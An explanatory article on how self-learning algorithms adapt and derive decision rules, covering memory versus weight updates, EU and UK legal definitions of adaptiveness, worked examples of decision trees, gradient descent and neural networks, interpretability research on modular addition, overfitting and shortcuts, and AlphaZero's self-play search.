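# Self-learning algorithms: how they adapt, derive decision rules and reach solutions people struggle to follow

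## What a self-learning system is and which parts of it change

A self-learning algorithm is a computer procedure that derives its own decision rule from data or experience. People supply a goal and something to learn from, but they do not write the steps that lead from a case to an answer. Such algorithms sort mail, recommend films, predict when a machine part will fail and generate chatbot text. All of them derive a rule before they go into service, but only some keep changing it afterwards. The large language models behind chatbots, the best-known systems of 2026, mostly do not.

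### A written rule and a learned one

A programmer can write a spam filter that moves a message to the junk folder if it contains the word "prize" and the sender is not in the address book. This is a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the filter will do, and the filter will keep doing it until somebody edits the rule. When spammers switch to "pr1ze", the programmer has to write another rule.

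A learned filter starts from examples instead. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use the same case, in which people label a stock of emails as spam or not spam, and the system finds patterns in them that it then applies to new mail. A very simple version holds one number per word. Suppose the number is 2.1 for "prize", 1.4 for "click" and −1.8 for "meeting", and the filter junks any message that totals more than 2. A message with "prize" and "click" totals 3.5 and goes to junk. Adding "meeting" lowers the total to 1.7, so the message stays in the inbox.

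Those numbers, which no programmer chose, are the model's parameters, also called weights, and together they encode its decision rule. Training sets them by measuring how badly the filter sorts the labelled mail, shifting the numbers a little so that it sorts better, and repeating. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, in this case the number of wrongly sorted messages. Once the filter sorts real mail, it is in use, or deployed.

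The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it. For example, a mail filter can meet its objective by making very few errors on the labelled mail, yet fail its purpose by junking a job offer its owner was waiting for.

In supervised learning, a system learns from labelled examples. In self-supervised learning, it makes its own labels from raw data, for instance by predicting the next word of a sentence and checking the guess against the actual word. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward rather than correct answers, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward, as when a robot arm learns to grasp objects by trial and error. A decision rule that chooses actions is called a policy. Language models are usually trained in more than one of these ways, first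 with self-supervised learning on a large amount of text and then in further rounds, often of reinforcement learning, to shape how they behave.

### Four things that all go by the name of adaptation

A customer told that a product "learns from you" still doesn't know which part of it changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of update methods by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, sorts the methods by the part that changes: the parameters, the context (the text a model works from) or an external memory. For parameters, it also matters a good deal whether the changes happen while the system is running or back at the developer's.

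Parameters can change during use. Each time a user presses "not spam", the filter could lower the numbers for the words in that message, and it would then apply a slightly different rule to the next message. Some recommendation systems similarly adjust to people's behaviour in real time.

More often, the developer gathers new data, retrains the system, tests the new version and replaces the old one with it. The product seems to evolve over a year, but each version is a frozen model, meaning that its parameters do not change while it is in use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to its customers this way on 17 November 2026, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

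Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied the difficulty of retraining models at Bosch that had to cover 25 product configurations over five years. Training only on the newest configuration risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when new data overwrite the parameters, and the machines produce too much sensor data for a factory to store it all and retrain from scratch each time. Methods designed to learn new configurations without losing earlier abilities reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included plain further training and a separate model for each configuration.

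A language model's behaviour can also change a lot without any training. The prompt is the text the model receives with a request, including instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. A frozen model can follow a house style in the prompt that it has not seen before, or pick up a task from a handful of examples. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro can accept a prompt of roughly two million tokens (word fragments), or about 25 novels. But a new conversation starts without the earlier prompt's contents unless somebody supplies them again.

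The usual way to supply it again is stored memory, in which software writes notes to a database outside the model and later copies the relevant ones into the prompt. Transformer explains that this is how Anthropic's Claude seems to remember a user. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes similar features in ChatGPT, which retains details about its users, and in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which takes notes on users' preferences and feedback.

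A system can learn through notes of this sort. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave AI agents (language models that operate software tools) 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each. After every attempt, the agent was told whether it had succeeded and wrote itself a rule of the form "when this situation arises, then do that". With only this feedback, the model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory. When it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. No parameter changed in either case. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 also each beat their own no-memory score when using notes the other had written, which would make no sense if the learning were stored in one model's parameters. However, the three researchers work for the company whose memory system they tested,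 and the benchmark's feedback was always correct, which no bank could guarantee.

### What deployed language models have, and what they lack

In late 2026, most deployed language models adapt through the prompt and periodic new versions, and many products add stored memory. Their parameters do not change during use. As Transformer points out, praising an answer in a chat does not alter the model's weights.

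Developers have reasons besides forgetting to keep a model's weights fixed. If every conversation could change the weights, hostile users could train the model to be abusive, and even well-meaning users might gradually weaken its earlier training. Each update would also require new evaluation and safety testing. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM architect Gabe Goodhart argues for static weights: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

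Researchers are testing ways for models to update their own weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers a method that Google Research described in October 2026, in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it learned during use into its long-term weights. The method is still a research result, with no announced product. In November a group from six American universities reported that a model had edited some of its own 27 billion weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the gains did not accumulate because every session started again from the original weights. According to the same article, three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and nobody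 had yet replicated the work.

The start-up Trajectory, profiled by Inc. Russia, lets customers connect an open model to their own applications, collect data on how well it performs and retrain it automatically. The model is still being retrained, but the cycle is much shorter and takes less of an engineer's time.

Some people think a long enough prompt will close the gap. New employees often need six months before they are worth their salary, and on this view, a model could keep its weights unchanged if six months of experience fitted into its prompt. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues instead that adding ever more context does not scale, and that compressing experience into the weights is part of what makes it useful in new situations.

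The Berkeley comparison gives the essay some support. The researchers adapted a small model, Qwen3-8B, to three unrelated tasks in turn. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights alone, raised performance on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. This shows that a model can lose what it has learned even when its weights don't change. The only method to finish all three tasks at or above its starting level did change the weights, but kept the model close to its earlier behaviour. It is unclear how far these results apply to much larger models with far longer prompts.

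### What the law calls adaptiveness

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital to the Act explains adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that allow the system's behaviour to change during use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that, after adapting, the system may give a different result for the same input.

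The word "may" means that a system can count as AI without this ability. It must be able to infer how to produce its outputs, but that inference can take place while the developer is building the system. A spam filter that derived its rule from labelled mail and has not changed since is therefore an AI system under the Act. Adaptiveness is still relevant to a provider's later duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

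Stored memory is hard to classify because the definition is based on behaviour and does not mention parameters. A chatbot with memory can answer the same question differently in January and March even if its weights have not changed. On a plain reading of the definition, that is adaptiveness. A narrower reading would reserve "self-learning" for changes to the model itself. The guidelines do not address this question.

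The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation uses a similar word, "adaptivity", for a different idea. It defines AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity there means that developers train a system "once or continually", that the system works by inferring patterns people often cannot easily discern, and that it may develop kinds of inference its programmers did not foresee. One of the white paper's examples is an image generator, which counts as adaptive because it has learned from large amounts of online content. If that generator stopped learning on the day of its release, it would still be adaptive in the British sense but not in the EU's.

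### Changing and opaque are separate properties

The British definition also ties learning to patterns that people struggle to see. Learning and opacity often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model is opaque if a person cannot follow its decision rule by inspecting it, whether or not the rule is still changing.

| | A person can read the rule | A person cannot follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
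| **Fixed in use** | Hand-written mail filter | Language model with frozen weights |
| **Changing in use** | Forecast of tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | Recommender that adjusts to behaviour in real time |

The temperature forecast is an example from the Commission's guidelines of a system too simple to count as AI. Its single parameter, the average, takes a new value every day, and anyone can check it by hand. The formula never changes, but the procedure by which a recommender updates itself may be just as constant. In both systems, the numbers that produce the next output change, but a person can take in all of them only in the forecast.

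The distinction matters to whoever has to approve a system. Last month's test results still apply to a frozen model, but freezing it doesn't make it readable. An inspector can fully understand a readable rule, but if the rule changes daily, the version approved on Monday will be out of date by Friday.

Agents with stored memory fit more than one category in the table. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes external memory as open to inspection and in principle reversible, but with a higher cost per query, and memory held in parameters as opaque to an auditor. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday. Nobody can point to where the weights store it, which also makes it hard to delete, whereas in a database it is one line. But reading the stored notes doesn't reveal the decision rule, because a frozen, opaque model selects and interprets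 them.

### Three reasons why a person cannot follow a rule

"Opaque" is a loose word. In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a researcher at Berkeley, distinguished opacity that comes from deliberate secrecy, from lack of technical training, and from a mismatch between the way machine learning works at scale and the way people reason.

All three can affect a spam filter. A mail provider may keep its word scores secret to protect its business and to keep spammers from using them to write messages that get past the filter. The remedy is to disclose the scores to the public or, failing that, to an auditor. Even if the provider publishes the code, most customers cannot read it, so they need either training or help from a trustworthy person who has that training.

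Burrell's remaining kind of opacity persists even when a system is public and the people examining it are trained. Anyone can follow the filter when it uses three words and three numbers. With fifty thousand words, each number still has a plain meaning, but no reader can keep track of how they all combine in a given message. A neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weighted connections, is even harder to follow, because a single weight usually means nothing apart from the others. The 27-billion-weight model in The Rio Times' report is free to download, and the people who study it have the training to do so. They can print out every number in it and still be unable to say, from the numbers alone, why it got a particular maths problem wrong.

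## How a decision rule is derived from data

Training a model with 27 billion weights follows much the same procedure as training a model with one, and the procedure is short enough to work through by hand. Lending is a convenient example because a bank with good records already has some facts about each past borrower and the outcome of each loan.

### A decision tree

For example, a bank might have ten past borrowers, five of whom defaulted. It knows each one's debt ratio, the percentage of monthly income spent on debt payments.

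| Debt ratio (%) | 12 | 18 | 22 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 44 | 48 | 55 | 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | repaid | repaid | default | repaid | repaid | repaid | default | default | default | default |

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. To build one, an algorithm looks for the question that best separates the defaulters from the rest, which requires a measure of how mixed a group is. A common measure is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. For the ten borrowers this is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5, the highest value possible with two outcomes. A group in which everybody repaid, or everybody defaulted, has an impurity of 0.

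The algorithm then tries a cut between each pair of neighbouring debt ratios. A cut at 40 per cent leaves six borrowers below, one of whom defaulted, and four above, all of whom defaulted. The lower group's impurity is 1 − (1/6)² − (5/6)² = 0.278, and the upper group's is 0. Weighting each by its share of the borrowers gives 0.6 × 0.278 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.167. A cut at 33.5 per cent would give 0.32 and a cut at 46 per cent 0.29, and none of the nine possible cuts does better than 0.167. If the bank had also recorded income or age, the algorithm would have tried cuts on those too and kept the best one overall. The result is a rule:

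*If the debt ratio is above 40 per cent, predict default. Otherwise, predict repayment.*

The algorithm set the cut at 40 per cent, without anyone at the bank choosing that figure. Any cut between 36 and 44 would separate these ten people equally well, and the algorithm uses the midpoint by convention. An applicant at 38 per cent therefore passes because of that convention, since none of the ten people falls between 36 and 44.

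The rule misclassifies one borrower, the defaulter at 22 per cent. The algorithm can then split each group in the same way until it reaches a limit that people set, such as a maximum number of questions or a minimum group size. It makes the best cut available at each step and never revises earlier ones, so it can miss two cuts that help only in combination. One remedy is a random forest, which builds many trees from varied samples of the data and takes the majority vote of their predictions. Forests are usually more accurate than single trees, but with five hundred trees a reader can no longer follow how the forest reaches its result.

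### Logistic regression and gradient descent

A tree-building algorithm can go through a finite list of cuts. A weight can take any value, so instead of trying them all, gradient descent starts from one value and repeatedly shifts it a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The spam filter with one number per word works almost the same way, but compares its total with a threshold. With one input x and one weight w, the total is wx and the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive totals give probabilities close to 1.

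Let x be the number of payments a borrower missed last year, and let y be 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. After each borrower, the algorithm replaces the weight w with

w + η(y − p)x.

The term y − p is the gap between what happened and what the model predicted. Because this gap is multiplied by x, a borrower with more missed payments shifts the weight further, and one with none doesn't shift it at all. The learning rate η (eta) is a small number that a person chooses to set the size of the steps. The formula, which comes from calculus, moves w in the direction that raises the probability the model gives to the actual outcome.

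Training starts with w = 0 and η = 0.1. The first borrower missed two payments and defaulted, so x = 2 and y = 1. With a weight of 0, the model predicts a default probability of 0.50. The new weight is 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.1, which raises the prediction for this borrower to 0.55. The next borrower missed one payment and repaid. The model predicts a default probability of 0.525, so the weight falls to 0.1 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.525) × 1 = 0.0475. After many passes through the records, the weight settles near the point where the increases and decreases cancel out.

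A learning rate of 10 would have moved the weight from 0 to 10 after the first borrower and back almost to 0 after the second. With a rate of 0.00001, the weight would eventually reach a suitable value, but it would take a very long time. People still choose the learning rate and make many other decisions, although the algorithm calculates the weights itself.

A real model would have several inputs, plus a constant term so that a borrower with no missed payments doesn't automatically get a default probability of 0.5. It would still be readable. For instance, if the weight on missed payments settled at 0.7, each further missed payment would roughly double the odds of default, with the other inputs held constant.

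### A neural network

Logistic regression on the raw inputs cannot learn some patterns. Suppose that applications go wrong when the income an applicant states is either higher or lower than the income in the bank's records. Any weighted sum of the two figures that rises when the stated income is too high will fall when it is too low.

A neural network solves this by putting a layer of units called neurons between the inputs and the output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and passes it through a simple function, most commonly ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. For example, one neuron could have a weight of +1 on stated income and −1 on recorded income, and another the reverse. If stated income is 50,000 and recorded income is 40,000, they output 10,000 and 0, and if the figures are swapped, they output 0 and 10,000. An output neuron that adds the two gets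 10,000 both times, which is the size of the mismatch. The mismatch is a learned feature that was not in the original data, and later layers can build further features from it. Without ReLU or a similar function, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would gain nothing.

In practice, those weights start at random values instead of being set to +1 and −1 by hand, and training uses backpropagation to work out how to change them. The network makes a prediction for one borrower, and the algorithm compares it with the outcome. The algorithm then calculates how the error would change if each weight in the last layer rose slightly. It passes the error back along the connections, so that a neuron with a strong connection to the output receives a large share, and repeats the calculation for the layer before. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight, and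 gradient descent then adjusts all the weights at once. Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled outcome with a reward, but a network's weights still usually change in similar steps.

This procedure does not produce an explicit statement of the rule. The objective measures only the error at the output, so it makes no difference to training whether one neuron represents a feature or three hundred neurons share it. In a distributed representation, a feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron may take part in several features. The individual weights are also partly arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. A bank's network might therefore treat applicants quite differently on either side of a 40 per cent debt ratio even though the number 40 appears nowhere in it.

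### A learned rule that people have read

Even so, researchers have recovered the rule from some small networks. In the best-known case, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind chatbots, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as the hours on a clock do after 12. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

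The network learned to turn numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer, since 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2.

The network has no direct way to add angles. For each number it stores a sine and a cosine, which together fix a point on the circle, and it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

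cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.866 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.866, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, and outputs the candidate with the highest score. Here that is 2 o'clock, which scores 1, while 1 and 3 o'clock score 0.87 and 8 o'clock scores −1.

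With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are about 3° apart and have nearly equal scores. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers sit 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. Numbers that are close on one circle are mostly far apart on another. If the five scores counted equally, the right answer would total 5, while the numbers just above and below it would total about −2.

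Nanda and colleagues found that the formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, but their stronger evidence that the network computes this formula comes from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network considerably worse. Removing everything else cut its error by 70 per cent. An explanation that merely resembled the computation would be unlikely to pass both tests.

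A single neuron contributes little to the answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler two-layer network with 512 neurons that added modulo 23. After training, each neuron worked at a single frequency and gave a noisy signal about the answer. Neurons that shared a frequency had their waves shifted by different amounts, spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancelled when the output layer added up their signals. This majority vote produced most of the answer. Random starting weights determined which frequency each neuron got. All the frequencies in a neuron grow during training, but the one that starts out largest and best aligned grows fastest and soon dominates.

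That account leaves open why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the analysis by He and colleagues breaks the weights into waves from the start, and so assumes that waves are relevant to addition. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

The number of neurons a network uses for a calculation depends on training details unrelated to the arithmetic. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and measured how evenly the outgoing weights were distributed over a layer of 256 neurons. Standard training gave an effective count of about 154 neurons. When the researchers rescaled the learning signal to be the same size for every neuron, the count rose to about 254, and test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. Both versions used the same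 wave-based computation, although someone who inspected them neuron by neuron could easily have concluded that they followed different rules. The more evenly distributed version was more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, while the concentrated version adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

Reading a rule also depends on using the right mathematical tool. Earlier work had suggested that networks multiply by a messier method than the one they use to add, because their weights seemed to contain every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examined a network that multiplied modulo 113 and found that this apparent mess came from analysing the network with waves suited to addition. Waves suited to multiplication revealed a few clear frequencies. The network was in effect using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is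 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1, the same result as subtracting 7 from 2 × 4 = 8.

According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), researchers have found something similar in much larger, general-purpose language models, which represent numbers on several circles even when doing ordinary addition. One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. But this is one of a great many mechanisms, and Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to interpret a network that could only add, so explaining large models takes other methods.

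### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that even when a task has one neat solution, not every network finds it. The researchers trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One kind could learn how much attention to give each input, as a normal transformer does. In the other, the researchers fixed the attention so that both inputs always counted equally.

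The normal version appeared to use the angle method above, which they named the Clock. It requires multiplying one input's sine or cosine by the other's, which learned attention can do. With fixed attention, the network seemed to use another method, which they named the Pizza. It also places both numbers on the circle, but then takes their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. For 9 and 5 o'clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, or 2 o'clock again. This method doesn't need to multiply the inputs. An operation like absolute value is enough, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute it, as in the mismatched incomes example.

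The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 9 and 3 o'clock is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4. Because the centre has no direction, the midpoint can't distinguish these two sums, although their answers differ. When two numbers are only nearly opposite, the midpoint is still close to the centre and the signal is weak. Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness. In the fixed-attention network, confidence in the right answer depended heavily on the distance between the two inputs, while in the normal network it mostly did not. With only one of its circles left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three, it got 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the method side by side, and others used arrangements that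 weren't circles.

Two papers from 2025 dispute the conclusion, in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10, because each remainder narrows the candidates. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but the paper shows that neurons narrow the candidates in a looser way. Each neuron is active for a band of candidate answers that lie close together on its circle, and a modest number of circles is enough to single out one answer. In networks that learn their own representation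 of the inputs or have more than one hidden layer, that number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together, whereas the earlier work had relied on weights and outputs. In the first layer after attention, the supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement as the Pizza network. Comparisons across hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result.

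The first claim is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found, since two programs can carry out the same plan with different steps, and whether to call them one algorithm or two is partly a choice about how much detail to include. The second is a factual claim about which steps the networks take, and it directly contradicts the 2023 paper. It carries considerable weight because it rests on a direct examination of the same networks. But Sager and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still treat the Pizza as an alternative computation and report checks that rule it out in their own networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also note that their analysis covers only modular addition.

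After three years of studying networks that perform modular addition, the arithmetic used to add hours on a clock, experts still disagree about whether two networks follow the same rule, even though they can inspect every weight. A bank that wants to know whether this year's credit model "works the same way" as last year's should first decide at what level of description to compare them.

### When the derivation goes wrong

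All three procedures find a rule that fits the data they were given. To check whether the rule also fits other data, developers usually set aside some of the data before training and test the finished rule on it. Testing on this held-out data detects one common failure much better than another.

Overfitting means learning chance details of the training examples along with the pattern. With two more cuts in the lower group, the loan tree can isolate the lone defaulter at 22 per cent, and the rule becomes "predict default if the debt ratio is above 40 per cent, or between 20 and 24.5 per cent". This rule gets all ten training borrowers right, where the shorter rule got nine. Suppose the bank held out ten other borrowers, including two who had ratios of 21 and 23 per cent and repaid. If the shorter rule gets nine of the ten right, including those two, the longer rule gets only seven, because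 the rules disagree about nobody else. The longer rule's drop from 100 per cent to 70 per cent is the sign of overfitting. In an extreme case, a tree allowed to split on customer numbers can sort every past borrower perfectly without learning anything that helps predict whether a new one will default.

The addition network soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By removing the key frequencies at different points in training, Nanda and colleagues showed that the network mainly memorised for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built up the trigonometric method while its held-out results stayed poor, and finally lost the memorised answers. They attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights,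 because the general method solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. Without this penalty or a similar one, their networks never made the jump. With enough training pairs, the networks generalised without a delay.

A poor held-out score therefore shows that the outputs are unreliable, which is what matters to a bank, but it doesn't show that the network has learned nothing general. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that were trained on addition data with many wrong labels and reached an accuracy of 0.40 per cent. The researchers then extracted the wave positions from the networks' weights and built idealised networks around them, which reached 95.8 per cent. They knew what sort of structure to look for, which a lender with an overfitted credit model does not.

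Held-out data also become less reliable with repeated use. If the bank tries fifty versions of a tree and keeps the one with the best held-out score, part of that score is luck. The usual precaution is to keep another set that nobody uses until the choice is final.

Shortcut learning is harder to catch. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the available data for a reason that won't hold in use. Suppose a bank trains a network on scans of 1,000 old loan files, half of them from borrowers who defaulted. The collections department stamped 480 of the 500 defaulters' files and, by mistake, 10 of the others. A network that learns only to detect the stamp gets 480 + 490 = 970 files right, or 97 per cent. If the bank holds out 200 of the files at random, the network will also score about 97 per cent on those, because they were stamped in the same way. But a new application has no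 stamp, since the loan hasn't been made yet, so the network would predict that every applicant will repay.

| | Training data | Held-out data from the same source | Data from the setting of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overfitting** | High score | Low score | Low score |
| **Shortcut** | High score | High score | Low score |

The addition network was much easier to check. It had only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could test every pair left out of training, and no untested kind of input remained on which a shortcut could fail. A lender cannot list every possible applicant, so the next best option is to choose held-out data that differ from the training data in the way that real use will, such as files from another branch or applications as they looked on the day they arrived.

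Somebody who already suspects a particular feature can test it more directly by removing it, which is a simple version of what Nanda and colleagues did with frequencies. The bank can erase the stamp from the held-out scans and run them through the network again. If the network relies on the stamp alone, it will predict repayment for every file, and its accuracy will drop from 97 per cent to about 50.

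## How search produces solutions nobody demonstrated

A credit model learns from loans that a bank has already made, but a game-playing program can generate its own examples by trying moves that nobody has played and testing whether they lead to a win. A system that can act and receive a score can outperform the people whose examples it learned from, or learn without their examples.

### Imitation and trial

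Suppose that in a certain Go position experts play move A 70 per cent of the time, move B 29 per cent and move C 1 per cent. A network trained to imitate them does best on its objective by giving the moves those same probabilities. If C wins most often, the network cannot learn this, because its data record only which moves the experts chose.

A network trained to imitate experts can still outperform the individual experts it learns from. If three experts choosing between two moves are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 10.4 per cent of the time, and a network can learn to follow the majority. But when nearly all experts make the same mistake, the network will make it too.

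A system with a score can instead play each move in a hundred games. If A wins 50, B wins 48 and C wins 60, the system shifts towards C, whatever the experts do. It can do this without a theory of why C works, but it needs a score that a computer can calculate without already knowing the best move. The rules of Go supply one, because counting the points at the end takes no skill at playing. The system also has to try C. A Go board has 361 intersections, and each move allows hundreds of replies, so choosing which moves to try is much of the difficulty.

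### AlphaZero's loop

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules and a neural network with random weights, and trained a separate copy for each game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). For each position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a value, which estimates the final result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

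Before each move, the program runs a tree search made up of many short simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network estimates that position's value, and the search includes the estimate in the running average for every move on the path, switching the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, then chose a move with probability proportional to the number of simulations that had gone through it.

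When the game ends, the program has a record of every position, the share of simulations each move received there, and the final result. Gradient descent then brings the network's probabilities closer to those shares and its values closer to the result. The next games use the updated network, which makes their searches stronger, and the stronger searches give the network better targets.

This works only if the search improves on the network's first guess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes a version for people with limited computing power, gives the example of a network that at first favours a move because it wins a pawn. Simulations then explore the opponent's replies. If one reply traps the piece that took the pawn, the move's average value falls and the search shifts to other moves.

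### The selection rule

At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N/(1 + n).

Here Q is the average value of the simulations through the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations through the move, and N is the number through the position. People choose the constant c. The fraction is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the rule in this form.

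With c = 1 and N = 100, two moves might compare as follows:

| | P | Q | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Favoured move** | 0.6 | 0.50 | 99 | 0.6 × 10/100 = 0.06 | 0.56 |
| **Unlikely move** | 0.01 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.01 × 10/2 = 0.05 | 0.75 |

The next simulation goes to the unlikely move, although the network gave it a probability of only 1 per cent. If the simulation finds a strong reply and returns a value of 0.10, the move's average drops to 0.40 and its score to about 0.43, so the search goes back to the favoured move. If the value stays at 0.70, the unlikely move receives every remaining simulation (ignoring other legal moves). After 800 simulations, it has 701 and the favoured move has 99. Training then raises the network's probability for the unlikely move from 1 per cent towards 88 per cent. After many such corrections, the network proposes moves of this kind from the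 start, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

The table starts after the unlikely move has had its first simulation, which is harder to get. If the program counts the Q of an untried move as 0, the move scores 0.01 × 10/1 = 0.1, far below 0.56. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to the network's probabilities at the current position during training. If the noise raises P to 0.1, the untried move scores 1.0 and the search simulates it. The limited-budget chess program also varies where its games begin. Roughly half start after a short random opening, and the rest start from stored positions with alternatives still to explore.

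A higher value of the constant c also sends more simulations to moves with a poor average so far. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) starts c at about 2.5 and raises it slowly as simulations accumulate. At 2.5, the two moves in the table would score 0.65 and 0.825, and the search would make the same choice.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games with a minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. However, the chess version trained on 44 million games generated by 5,000 specialised processors, far more games than any human plays. The same method can train a network for each game, but the network's skill does not transfer to other games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained on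 shogi cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator, because the rules determine exactly what each move does to the board. A bank cannot grant the same loan 800 times and compare the outcomes. If it built a simulated borrower instead, the search would find the policy that works best in the simulation, even where the simulation is wrong about real borrowers.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, first learned by imitating experts in thousands of their games, then played thousands more against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

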